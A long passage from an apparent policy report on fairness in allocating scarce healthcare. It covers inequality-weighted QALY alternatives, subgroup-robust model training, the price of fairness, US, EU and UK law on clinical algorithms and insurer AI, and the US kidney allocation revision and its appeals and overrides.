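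This may be why Braithwaite (2025), in *A Parsimonious Approach to Remediate Concerns about QALY-Based Discrimination*, concludes that values of about 1 to 2 could answer concerns about disability or age in some cases. Braithwaite applied a standard index of inequality to a hypothetical life-saving treatment for people of different ages and levels of disability, and did not change the QALY's trade-off between length and quality of life.

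Some patients would not benefit. If Roberto had been healthy until last month, he and Cecile would have had the same lifetime health so far, and no value of e would put him first. John and colleagues accept this harsh result because they care about whole lives. Older people are also disadvantaged, as they are under any prioritarian rule based on whole lives.

Extra weight could also seem insulting if it treats disabled people as especially needy. John and colleagues answer that the ratings should come largely from people who live with the condition. If deaf people report that deafness barely affects their lives, deafness would neither lower the value of saving them nor give them extra weight.

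### Protecting a subgroup during training

Developers who train a model on average loss face a similar choice between the total and the patients who do worst. They can set a minimum standard for every subgroup g:

minimise the average loss, subject to L_g ≤ k for every g

Or they can minimise the loss of whichever subgroup has the largest:

minimise max L_g

L_g is the average loss in subgroup g, and k is the highest loss the developers will accept. The earlier example, with 950 patients who have usual symptoms and 50 who have a rare disability, now includes a third model to choose from.

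| Model | Error rate among the 950 | Error rate among the 50 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 115 |
| 2 | 12% | 15% | 121.5 |
| 3 | 16% | 16% | 160 |

Ordinary training selects Model 1. Capping every group's error rate at 20% selects Model 2, and so does minimising the worst group's loss. Model 2 makes 6.5 more errors in total than Model 1.

A rule that requires equal error rates selects Model 3, which is worse than Model 2 for both groups. Philosophers object that if equality is all that matters, making some people worse off counts as an improvement even when nobody gains (the levelling-down objection). Prioritarians avoid this objection because they value benefits to the worst-off, not equality itself.

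Minimising the worst group's loss avoids it too, but can add many errors in one group to prevent very few in another. If developers found a model with a 14% error rate for everyone, this rule would select it over Model 2. The switch would cause 19 more errors among the 950 patients and prevent half an error among the 50. A minimum standard that capped each group's error rate at 20% would not require the switch.

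Levelling down also happens in practice. In 2022, Haoran Zhang and colleagues compared training methods for chest X-ray models and found that the methods that achieved equality between groups did so by making performance worse for all of them. A better objective cannot add information that the data lack. That same year, Stephen Pfohl and colleagues used health records to test methods meant to help the worst-served patients, and found that these rarely beat ordinary training.

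### The price of fairness when places are limited

A hospital can also keep the model unchanged and restrict how places are allocated. In the earlier screening example, two equal groups had 500 future cancers each, and 1,000 scans were available. The genetic score could identify people with a 12% risk in group 1 but only 7% in group 2.

| Rule | Cases found in group 1 | Cases found in group 2 | Total |
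|---|---|---|---|
| Find the most cases | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| At least 300 scans for each group | 84 | 21 | 105 |
| Proportional fairness | 60 | 35 | 95 |
| Find equally many in each group | 44 | 44 | 88 |

*Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) studies how much such rules can reduce the number of cases found. It defines the price of fairness as the number found without a rule divided by the number found with it. Here, finding equally many cases in each group lowers the total from 120 to 88, so the price of fairness is about 1.4.

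Requiring equal detection across groups can reduce the number of cases found by an arbitrarily large factor. Suppose there are two groups of 100,000 people, each with 100 cases of a rare disease, and a hospital has 100 tests. A model identifies every case in group 1 but does no better than chance in group 2. Giving group 1 all the tests finds 100 cases. To find equally many in each group, the hospital would have to give group 2 nearly all the tests, and would find about 0.2 cases in total on average. This is roughly a 500-fold reduction, and it gets larger as the disease gets rarer.

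Two well-known rules have this problem. Max-min fairness raises the number of cases found per person in the group where that number is lowest. Equal opportunity requires people with the disease to have the same chance of being tested in every group. When the disease is equally common in both groups, the two rules usually lead to the same allocation. Both then go further than giving each group an equal share, because they give more testing places to the group for which the model predicts less accurately.

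Proportional fairness, in the form Bachmat and Livni Navon propose, has a limited price. It maximises:

Σ (group's share of the population) × log(cases found per person in the group)

For two groups of equal size, this means maximizing the number of cases found in one group times the number found in the other. In the rare-disease example, each group would get 50 tests, and the hospital would find about 50 cases instead of 0.2. With an accurate risk model and two equal groups, the rule always finds at least half as many cases as testing without a fairness rule would. But if the groups differ in size, and the one in which the model identifies cases well is only a tenth of the population, the rule might find only a tenth as many.

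They also propose a more lenient version of equal opportunity. It compares the cases found in each group with the most the hospital could have found by giving that group every place. With two groups, this version also keeps at least half the cases, and in the cancer example it gives the same split as proportional fairness.

These are mathematical guarantees about the number of cases found, and losing half of those cases would be a large sacrifice. In the cancer example, the actual loss was about a fifth.

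### Which patients each repair helps

The repairs affect the four patients from the first section who stood to lose in different ways. B's years count for less because of a disability, C has fewer years to gain, D's needs are missing from the target, and E belongs to a group for which the model is less accurate.

| Repair | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| evLYG or HYT | Yes, for added years | No | No | No |
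| GRACE | Yes, if the disability came before the illness | No | No | No |
| Weights for lifetime health | Yes, if the disability is long-standing and e is high enough | Only if C has had less health so far | No | No |
| Minimum standard or worst-group training | No | No | No | Yes, if the data allow it |
| Limits on allocation rates | Yes, if B's group is protected | Yes, if C's group is protected | Partly | Partly |

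D gets the least help. If the target is next year's cost, training the model to perform better on the worst-served group would only make it better at predicting how little will be spent on people like D. A guaranteed share of places would help D's group, but the model would still choose the wrong people within it.

### Who chooses the weights?

John and colleagues do not say how much extra weight worse-off patients should get, and surveys have not settled it. In *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, 81.5% of respondents would give up some total health to reduce inequality. Their answers implied that a gain to the poorest fifth should count six to seven times as much as the same gain to the richest fifth. *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* found a similar weight, 7.2, with a median e of 9.1. An English study of screening for swollen arteries,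 *Population Health and Health Inequality Impacts of the National Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm*, used 3.5 as the latest national estimate. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, a systematic review, found that estimates vary widely and warned that the choice matters because putting equality first can mean more suffering and death overall.

These figures all concern rich and poor people, and they do not simply transfer to disability. A weight of 7.2 at e = 9.1 implies that the richest fifth has only about 24% more healthy years than the poorest fifth, but in the worked example A's lifetime total was twice B's. At the same e, B's gains would count almost 550 times as much as A's. One extra day for B would then outweigh nearly a year and a half for A, which few of the people surveyed can have meant.

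*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* describes a way to ask people about the results of a whole system instead. Participants compared pairs of outcomes for US heart allocation, such as more life-years per donor heart against more transplants for people from poor areas. An algorithm chose each question in light of the earlier answers and needed about 40 per person. The average weights were:

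| Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|
| Life-years gained per donor | 0.37 |
| Survival for a year on the waiting list | 0.28 |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 |
| Transplants for people who are hard to match biologically | 0.10 |
| Transplants for people from disadvantaged areas | 0.09 |
| Distance the heart travels | 0.04 |

The researchers then trained a policy to maximise the weighted sum and simulated it on records from April to December 2019. It achieved 95% of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US rules and 92% for a simpler rule that always chooses the patient with the most life-years to gain. Compared with that simpler rule, the trained policy raised the transplant rate from 60.8% to 66.2% for people from disadvantaged areas and from 56.2% to 59.5% for people who are hard to match. In the simulation, this reduced the life-years gained per donor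 heart by only about 0.1.

The weights came from 26 people in academic communities, who disagreed considerably. None of the six outcomes concerns age or disability, so the policy could score well while giving fewer hearts to older or disabled patients. The researchers argue that asking people to choose between patients confuses the means with the ends. This is a fair criticism, but people who see only totals cannot object to losses the totals omit.

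The right weights may also depend on circumstances. Hospitals often treat the sickest first in normal times and those most likely to survive in a crisis. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) shows that a simple switch between these rules can be inconsistent. Suppose two patients have survival chances of 30% and 60%, and the only ventilator would multiply either chance by 1.6. The hospital declares a crisis whenever its welfare score is below 0.5. In a crisis, its score is the average chance of survival, so it treats the stronger patient and scores 0.63, which means there is no crisis. In normal times, its score is the lowest chance of survival, so it treats the weaker patient and scores 0.48, which means there is a crisis.

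Their solution is to make the weight on the worst-off patient rise smoothly with overall welfare. In the simplest version, the welfare score v is also that weight:

v = (1 − v) × average chance + v × lowest chance

The table shows what happens when everyone's chances are halved.

| Chances without a ventilator | Score if the weaker patient gets it | Score if the stronger patient gets it |
|---|---|---|
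| 30% and 60% | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 15% and 30% | 0.262 | 0.270 |

The rule gives the weaker patient priority in the better situation but puts them second in the worse one. In a larger version of the model, it also begins to disfavor vulnerable patients as their share of the population grows. A disabled person with a lower chance of survival could therefore have priority in an ordinary week but lose it when ventilators run short.

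Echenique and colleagues also work out the opposite rule, under which concern for the worst-off grows as conditions get worse. They cite governments that moved education spending towards vulnerable pupils during crises. Both rules are mathematically consistent, so a health authority would have to decide whether to protect its worst-off patients less or more in an emergency.

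## What does the law now require of such systems?

No statute in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom sets how much extra weight a health service should give its worst-off patients. Legislators have regulated narrower matters, such as how payers value a treatment, how hospitals and manufacturers check prediction tools, and how insurers decide individual cases. Since 2024, courts and governments have struck out, delayed or rewritten parts of these rules.

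### US limits on QALYs

The main federal limit comes from the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The relevant section of the U.S. Code, *Limitations on certain uses of comparative clinical effectiveness research*, contains two bans. The first bars Medicare from deciding what to cover or how much to pay by setting a limit on cost per QALY, or any similar measure that gives a life less value "because of an individual's disability". For example, Medicare could not refuse to cover group B from this report's first section because the treatment cost more than a fixed amount per QALY. Researchers can still calculate QALYs, and the ban does not apply to Medicaid, the veterans' health service or private insurers.

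The second ban applies when Medicare uses research from an institute that the Act set up to compare treatments. Medicare may not treat extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable than extending someone else's. It may still consider that one treatment extends such patients' lives less than another does.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which lets Medicare negotiate the prices of some drugs, repeats the second ban almost word for word and applies it to comparative research from any source. The Act does not mention QALYs, but CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, has said it will not use them in negotiations. A measure such as evLYG, which values every added year equally, would probably satisfy both Acts. PIPC objects to CMS's interest in alternative measures, arguing that Congress did not intend the ban to prompt a search for loopholes.

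Congress has considered extending the ban to every federal health programme, including Medicaid. The House narrowly passed such a bill in February 2024, but the Senate did not. Opponents feared that the bill's vague reference to similar measures would make it harder for other agencies to negotiate drug prices. No extension appears to have become law since.

### The 2024 disability rule

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 prohibits disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. In May 2024, HHS added a rule, *Value assessment methods* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), that bars organisations it funds from denying or limiting care by using a measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability". The rule covers most hospitals, as well as state Medicaid programmes and the insurers they hire, so it applies to many decisions that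 the Affordable Care Act leaves out. These organisations cannot avoid it by paying someone else to do the valuation.

The rule applies only to the value placed on longer life. It might not help teenagers with Duchenne if a Medicaid programme put a low value on better quality of life and so refused a drug that only preserved the use of their arms. Before HHS adopted the rule, PIPC (2023) pointed out that the Affordable Care Act's ban has no such limit. The Alliance for Aging Research (2023) welcomed HHS's broad reference to any measure, because a ban on QALYs alone would let payers switch to similar methods.

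In September 2024, seventeen states sued to overturn the rule. They also asked the court to declare Section 504 unconstitutional, but dropped that argument in April 2025. Most later left the case. The remaining states objected mainly to a requirement to serve disabled people in the community, where appropriate, instead of in institutions, but still wanted the court to strike down the whole rule. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that Section 504 did not authorise that requirement, and HHS settled.

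Texas and HHS's *Corrected Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) lists the provisions the two sides agreed to remove, which do not include the ban on discriminatory valuation or the rules on medical treatment decisions. DREDF, a disability-rights group, reports that the judge approved the agreement on 23 September 2026 and that the rest of the rule still applies. The judge left the states free to refile their other claims.

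### Borrowing prices from countries that use QALYs

Since May 2025, the Trump administration has sought "most favoured nation" drug prices, which tie what US buyers pay to lower prices in other wealthy countries. Some of those countries use QALYs when they negotiate drug prices. A memorandum to a House committee, *Use of QALYs for Domestic Drug Pricing and Potential Legal Issues* (2021), had raised the question of whether copying such prices could violate US disability law.

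Suppose a country pays up to £30,000 per QALY. It would pay at most £270,000 for a treatment that gives a patient in group A 9 QALYs, and £180,000 for one that gives a patient in group B 6. A US payer that copied the second price would not calculate any QALYs, but the lower value placed on B's years would still affect what it paid. The Affordable Care Act forbids a QALY threshold, but it isn't clear that a foreign price counts as one.

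A lower price does not by itself harm patient B, and could make the treatment easier to get. B would be harmed if the company refused to sell at that price or stopped developing drugs for people like B. Price negotiations can also affect the threshold, since the UK raised NICE's threshold as part of a drug-pricing deal with the United States in December 2025.

### Checking the prediction tool

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded healthcare. A 2024 rule applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include screening tools, Fierce Healthcare reports. According to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*, the rule covers AI and other clinical algorithms and requires organisations to take steps to identify and reduce discrimination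 when they use them.

Since May 2025, hospitals and insurers have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use a protected trait as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. A model that predicted next year's cost from past bills alone could be missed by this search because it would not use a protected trait. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to it, but hospitals and insurers would not be required to check it for discrimination in advance.

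In October 2025, a court struck out the rule's provisions on gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force. HHS does not seem to have published a case in which it penalised a hospital under this rule over a decision support tool.

The ban on age discrimination has wider exceptions than the ban on disability discrimination. The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 allows a programme to use age if age is necessary to its normal operation or to an objective set by law. Under HHS's regulations, age must also stand in for another characteristic that the programme needs to measure, it must be a reasonable guide to that characteristic, and measuring the characteristic directly in each person must be impractical. The Act also allows "reasonable factors other than age", even if they disadvantage older people. A hospital could therefore have trouble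 defending a cut-off at 75 but little trouble defending one based on kidney function, although both would mainly exclude older people.

### The EU's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. It also classifies most AI medical devices this way, because an AI system is high-risk if it is a device that needs an outside body's approval, or a safety component of such a device. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), this includes most diagnostic and decision-support software, but not some low-risk devices that manufacturers can certify themselves. Legislators rejected a request from manufacturers' associations for device law alone to apply.

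European Union law will require developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, examine their data for bias, document accuracy and design the systems so that people can oversee them, but these duties have not yet begun. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for emergency triage systems and 2 August 2028 for medical devices because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

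Systems already in use by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A public hospital could therefore keep using an unchanged triage system that does not meet the rules for more than two and a half years after they start. The Commission has also proposed revising device law to limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices.

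Another amendment may help disabled patients sooner. European data protection law restricts the use of health data, which can make it hard to check whether a model works for people with a disability. The amended Act lets more developers, and the organisations that use their systems, process such data when strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. It does not require hospitals to collect data they lack.

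### Deciding each patient's case

US rules on insurers focus on whether someone has considered the individual patient. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. In February 2024 guidance, CMS said that an algorithm could help predict how long someone would need nursing-home care, but that the prediction alone could not justify ending coverage.

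In the earlier example of five patients who needed an average of 20 days, an insurer could not stop paying for the fifth on day 20 just because the model had predicted 20. It would have to show that this patient no longer met the coverage criteria. CMS proposed further safeguards for AI in November 2024 but did not adopt them in April 2025.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, sets similar requirements for state-regulated health insurers. The insurers' AI tools must use the patient's own clinical history and circumstances, and may not rely only on data about a group. Only a doctor or another qualified professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have also passed laws that restrict insurers' use of AI to refuse care. These state laws generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage or to employers that pay their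 workers' medical bills directly.

*Doctors Not AI Act of 2026* (Skeete, 2026) describes a federal bill that would require a licensed professional to decide any denial involving medical judgement. The insurer would also have to disclose its use of AI and the reviewer's credentials. Requirements like these protect people whose needs differ from the average. They offer less protection when the coverage criteria are too strict, because a doctor who considers every detail of a case must still apply those criteria.

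### When UK law allows a difference

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 applies to health services whether or not they use AI. Treating someone worse because of their age is lawful if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The NHS could justify inviting women for routine breast screening only between 50 and 71 on this basis, since the balance of benefit and harm changes with age. The Act does not protect children under 18 from age discrimination in services.

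Treating someone worse directly because of a disability has no such defence. But a hospital often disadvantages disabled people because of something that results from the disability, such as a shorter life expectancy or slower recovery. It can justify this treatment if it is proportionate, and the same test applies to a general rule that puts disabled people at a particular disadvantage. The hospital must also make reasonable adjustments.

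To decide whether a rule is proportionate, a court considers how well it serves its aim, whether a less harmful rule would do, and whether the benefits outweigh the harm. In employment cases, wanting to save money is not enough on its own, but having to share out a limited budget can be a legitimate aim. Public bodies must also consider the effects on equality when they make a policy, as NICE did with its new health-state utilities, but this duty does not require a particular decision.

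### One hospital, four patients

Suppose a hospital has one intensive care bed and four patients with severe pneumonia. A model ranks them by their predicted chance of surviving five years.

| Patient | Chance of leaving hospital alive | True chance of being alive in five years | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 45, no disability | 80% | 75% | 75% |
| Aged 45, cerebral palsy | 80% | 75% | 55% |
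| Aged 45, muscle-wasting disease | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Aged 75, no disability | 80% | 45% | 45% |

In the United States, the limits on Medicare's use of QALYs would not apply, because a hospital is making the decision and the model does not rate quality of life. The Medicare Advantage rules and SB 1120 would not apply either, since they cover insurers' coverage decisions.

The patient with cerebral palsy has the strongest case, because the model's prediction is wrong. In its Federal Register explanation of the Section 504 rule, HHS wrote that hospitals may have to adjust scoring tools that misjudge disabled patients' risk of death. If the model uses disability or age as an input, Section 1557 would also require reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. A corrected prediction would put this patient level with the first patient.

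For the patient with a muscle-wasting disease, the prediction is accurate. The ban on discriminatory valuation might not help, because the model predicts fewer years of life for this patient but doesn't discount the value of each year. The rules on treatment decisions are more useful because they prohibit a hospital from refusing to treat a separate condition, here pneumonia, if it would treat a similarly situated patient without the disability. HHS wrote that in a crisis this prohibition can prevent a hospital from giving a disabled patient lower priority because of long-term life expectancy.

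The law's requirements are less clear outside a crisis, because HHS's reasoning relied partly on the shortage being temporary. That argument is weaker for donor organs, which are always scarce, although HHS also wrote that Section 504 covers the ranking of transplant patients. A hospital could argue that two people with different prospects are not similarly situated. The patient could answer that both would have the same chance of surviving pneumonia if given the bed.

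The 75-year-old could challenge the use of age as an input, and the hospital would then have to show why it could not measure frailty and organ function directly. The hospital could instead remove age and use the model to predict survival from those measurements and the patient's other illnesses. The 75-year-old might still come last, but the hospital could now argue that it was relying on reasonable factors other than age.

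If the hospital were in the EU, the AI Act would eventually require the developer to look for errors like the one affecting the patient with cerebral palsy. The Act would not prohibit ranking the other patients by accurate predictions of five-year survival. The EU's equality directives cover age and disability discrimination at work but not in healthcare, so the other patients would depend mainly on national law for protection.

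In Great Britain, the hospital would have to justify both its use of age and the disadvantage to the patient with a muscle-wasting disease. A court could ask why the hospital measured survival at five years when a shorter period might serve its aim with less harm. If the hospital wanted only to save lives in the current emergency, it would struggle to answer, because all four patients are equally likely to leave hospital alive. If it wanted to gain the most years of life from each bed, a five-year measure would be easier to defend.

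### What weaker US enforcement changes

A model that never uses race or disability as an input can still disadvantage people indirectly. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against this kind of discrimination, known in US law as disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations on race discrimination by organisations that receive federal money.

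This matters most for race discrimination. In 2001, the Supreme Court ruled that individuals could not sue over disparate impact under those regulations, which left enforcement to the agencies. The cost-based risk score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, so a Black patient whom it ranked too low would struggle to prove intentional discrimination. If the agencies do not act, a hospital has less legal reason to look for the error, even though correcting it could improve care overall.

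Disabled people can sue under Section 504, but the courts have limited what they can win. In 1985, the Supreme Court upheld a Tennessee rule that cut Medicaid coverage from 20 hospital days a year to 14. About 27% of disabled patients who used hospitals needed more than 14 days, compared with 8% of other patients, but the Court reasoned that disabled people still had meaningful access to the same 14 days. At least one federal appeals court has since held that Section 504 does not cover disparate impact at all, and in 2022 the Supreme Court ruled out damages for emotional distress.

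People must complain to the agency before they can sue under the Age Discrimination Act, and they can then ask a court only to stop the discrimination and award legal costs. Patients may also not know that a model ranked them. The pandemic triage complaints succeeded without a court ruling because HHS was willing to investigate, so a less active agency could weaken these protections without changing the regulations.

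### Accurate predictions, disputed aims

Stricter enforcement would still leave some patients without a legal claim. Suppose a fifth patient, aged 45, has a 50% chance of being alive in five years because of poverty, poor housing and years without good healthcare. The model predicts this correctly. Poverty is not a protected trait under Section 504, Section 1557, the Age Discrimination Act or the Equality Act, so this patient could rank 25 percentage points below the first and have no discrimination claim based on poverty.

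The law also leaves most of the choice between objectives to health services. None of these statutes requires a hospital to maximise lives instead of life-years, or to hold a lottery when two patients have similar prospects. US disability law restricts some reasons for ranking a patient lower, and British law can require a public body to justify a rule that disadvantages a protected group. A health service that meets those requirements can still choose an objective that many patients think is unfair.

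Courts are reluctant to make that choice. In 1995, an English health authority refused to pay £75,000 for further treatment for Jaymee Bowen, a ten-year-old with leukaemia, partly because the treatment was unlikely to work. The Court of Appeal would not overturn the decision. The judge, Sir Thomas Bingham, said that health authorities had to allocate a limited budget "to the maximum advantage of the maximum number of patients", and that a court could not make that judgement for them.

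## Which checks help a patient whom the objective fails?

Courts mostly leave the choice of objective to health services, so patients it disadvantages depend on the services' own checks. One check is to let the public help choose the objective. The United States did this when it revised its rules for allocating donor kidneys, a process that began in 2003 and ended with a new system in December 2014.

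### How the public changed the US kidney formula

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, had come to rank patients mainly by waiting time. Many older patients received kidneys that would outlast them, while some younger patients received kidneys that soon failed. OPTN's kidney committee first proposed ranking patients by life-years from transplant (LYFT), which compared how long each patient could expect to live with a particular kidney with how long they could expect to live on dialysis.

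In a talk about the revision, Robinson and Rosenblat describe a public meeting in Dallas in February 2007. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, objected that LYFT would penalise him for delaying his need for a transplant by looking after himself. His daughters had inherited the disease and would face the same penalty. In a simulation that supported his point, people in their twenties received three times their previous share of transplants, and the share going to people over 50 fell by about half.

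OPTN nevertheless asked for comments on LYFT the following year (OPTN, 2008) and held another forum in January 2009 before looking for alternatives. Robinson and Rosenblat attribute LYFT's rejection to the clear evidence about age. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System*, from 2012, instead attributes it to complexity. A patient's priority could change greatly from one kidney to the next, so hospitals would have struggled to keep everyone ready for surgery.

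The committee then considered age matching, which gave priority to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. The committee's chair said officials had warned that this "could constitute age discrimination and be illegal", according to KFF Health News' *Kidney Sharing System May Change To Better Accomodate Older Patients*.

The final rule uses predicted survival to allocate only the best fifth of kidneys. A formula predicts how long each adult would live after a transplant, and the fifth with the longest predicted survival get priority for these kidneys, after children and some other patients. Waiting time still largely determines who gets the rest. *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System* (Friedewald, 2013) showed OPTN's board how the versions compared in simulations.

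| Version | Extra life-years per year | Transplants going to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT, with kidneys shared nationally | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching, plus priority by predicted survival | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Final rule | 8,380 | 52% |

The final rule yielded about 17,400 fewer simulated life-years per year than LYFT. It kept roughly 2,600 more transplants for people over 50, a loss of nearly seven life-years for each additional transplant.

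Age still matters under the final rule. In Friedewald's figures, people aged 56 or over made up 46% of the waiting list, but none of them qualified for priority for the best kidneys. The new formula combined age with diabetes, time on dialysis and earlier transplants, rather than using it as an explicit boundary as age matching had.

### Results, and the price of a decade's delay

*KAS Turns Four* (Stewart, Wilk and Klassen, 2019) examined the results up to 2018. Its three authors worked for the organisation that ran the system. The share of transplants going to people aged 65 or over fell from 23% to 18%, then recovered almost completely. The share of all transplants that gave one of the best 35% of kidneys to someone in that age group fell from 6% to 3%, so the system did change who got the longest-lasting kidneys.

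Black patients' share of transplants rose from about 32% to nearly 40% and then settled at 34%, close to their 32% share of the waiting list. It rose partly because waiting time now starts when a patient begins dialysis, even if a doctor adds them to the list years later. The revision also aimed to reduce waste, but hospitals still discarded 18–20% of recovered kidneys. Stewart and colleagues did not measure whether patients gained the predicted life-years, so any estimate of the life-years lost to the delay has to come from the simulations.

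At 8,380 life-years a year, a ten-year delay would have lost about 84,000, but this overstates the loss because it counts every year that recipients live after a transplant, including years they would have lived on dialysis. OPTN also estimated the gain compared with staying on the waiting list. The median gain rose from 5.01 to 5.27 years per transplant, while the number of transplants fell slightly, from 11,531 to 11,365. Multiplying the median by the number of transplants, as OPTN did for its headline figure, gives an increase of only about 2,100 life-years a year, or 21,000 over a decade. The other three-quarters of the 8,380 came from choosing recipients who would have lived longer anyway.

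Designing and testing the system was bound to take time, but the change to waiting time did not depend on settling the dispute about age. It corrected a poor measure of how long people had been ill, and OPTN had approved a voluntary trial of it in 2004. Only three regional organisations joined, so patients elsewhere who had reached the list late had to wait until all the changes were introduced together.

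Public debate can also miss important questions. Robinson and Rosenblat found that participants hardly discussed geography, yet in the first half of 2018 the transplant rate was still 17 times as high in the best-served area as in the worst. In November 2017, a New York patient, Miriam Holman, sued over similar geographic boundaries for allocating lungs, and OPTN abandoned them within days.

Patients cannot count on a long public consultation before allocation rules change. OPTN (2026) reports that its board approved a change to lung allocation by emergency action, with public comment to follow within six months. In a February letter, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups complained that the lung committee's unanimous recommendations "appear to have been overridden".

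### Testing one trait at a time

A developer can publish a model's target, time horizon and exclusions without revealing its code. Those details can be enough to expose a problem, as they were for the patient group that foresaw the effect of the UK liver score's five-year limit.

Running invented patients through the model shows how large such an effect is. The US kidney formula is public, so anyone can do this. For an adult over 25 without diabetes, it is:

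score = 0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1) + 0.398 if the patient has had a transplant + 0.130 if the patient is not on dialysis

Diabetes adds 1.262 to the score and changes the size of the other terms. Lower scores mean longer expected survival. In 2013 the cut-off for priority was somewhere between 1.3 and 1.5.

| Patient | Score | Priority for the best kidneys |
|---|---|---|
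| Aged 40, no diabetes, dialysis or earlier transplant | 0.84 | Yes |
| The same, but aged 60 | 1.78 | No |
| The same, but with diabetes | 1.52 | No |
| The same, but with an earlier transplant | 1.23 | Yes |
| The same, but after five years on dialysis | 1.27 | Yes |
| The same, but with an earlier transplant and five years on dialysis | 1.67 | No |

For this patient, diabetes has the same effect as being almost 15 years older. The test cannot show whether that is fair, or even accurate. The last row also shows why developers need to test combinations, since neither an earlier transplant nor five years on dialysis would by itself remove the patient's priority.

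If a model does not use a trait as an input, changing that trait in an invented patient does not change the model's output. A wheelchair user and a non-disabled person with the same four inputs get the same kidney score, but the score could still be less accurate for one of them. Checking this requires real patients' outcomes, broken down by age and disability. The graphs in OPTN's 2012 proposal cover age, ethnicity, blood type and immune compatibility, but not disability.

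A public formula can be nearly as accurate as a more complicated one. Given two recipients, the kidney formula correctly predicts which will live longer about 69% of the time. OPTN found that adding every other available factor raised this only to about 71%.

### Appeals against a refusal

Even a well-tested rule will not suit every patient. Since 2011, a UK panel has considered appeals for people who need a liver transplant but do not meet the standard criteria for joining the waiting list. Each of the country's seven liver transplant centres has one vote, except the centre making the appeal, and an appeal for an adult needs four votes to succeed.

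The panel received 149 appeals between 2011 and 2020. It approved 118 of the 139 for adults and all 10 for children. Of the 118 adults, 95 received a transplant. Of those 95, 98% survived for one year and 90% for five, compared with national survival rates of about 95% and 83% for planned first transplants. The standard criteria would have excluded these transplant recipients, yet they did at least as well as patients who met the criteria.

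The good results partly reflect which cases doctors chose to put forward, since patients could not appeal on their own. There were only fifteen appeals a year, and nobody knows how many similar patients never had one. Approval puts a patient on the list but gives no extra priority, so the panel could not have helped a young adult whom the liver score ranked too low. At least 12 of the adults the panel approved died or became too ill for a transplant while waiting.

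Patients can challenge an insurance denial themselves, but most do not. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that these insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. About 380,000 appeals therefore succeeded, while 3.6 million denials went unchallenged. If just one in ten of the unchallenged denials was wrong, patients were wrongly denied care about 360,000 times without appealing, almost as often as they won on appeal.

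Some appeals succeed because a doctor supplies a missing document, so a reversal does not always mean the insurer made a mistake. Success may also depend on the reviewer's independence. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers large insurers' standard requests in 2025. Appeals succeeded 67% of the time in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately run Medicaid plans and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Only Medicare Advantage automatically sends a case to an outside reviewer when the insurer rejects an appeal. Federal inspectors have suggested that this outside review encourages insurers to check their own decisions more carefully, though other differences between the plans could also explain the higher success rate.

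### When staff override the ranking

Letting staff depart from a ranking can help an unusual patient, but it can also undo protections that took years to agree. US organ procurement organisations, which recover organs and offer them to hospitals, may skip the kidney list when they expect a kidney to be hard to place. The hospital that accepts it can then choose any of its own patients. In 2024, 22.6% of kidney transplants from deceased donors happened this way (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026, *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*).

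Researchers compared 4,313 pairs of kidneys, each pair from a single donor, in which only one kidney had gone to a patient in the proper order.

| Recipients | In order | Out of order |
|---|---|---|
| Median time on dialysis, for those who had it | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Black patients | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Median age | 57 | 60 |

The usual defence of skipping the list, that a kidney might otherwise go to waste, is less convincing when a hospital has already accepted the donor's other kidney through the normal process. In 2024, organisations typically started skipping the list for the second kidney at about the 28th patient, compared with the 393rd in 2020. Yu and colleagues note that regulators had begun judging these organisations partly on how many of the organs they recovered reached a patient. This new population-level target may have encouraged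 staff to bypass patients whom the kidney revision was meant to help.

### Do clinicians catch a model's mistakes?

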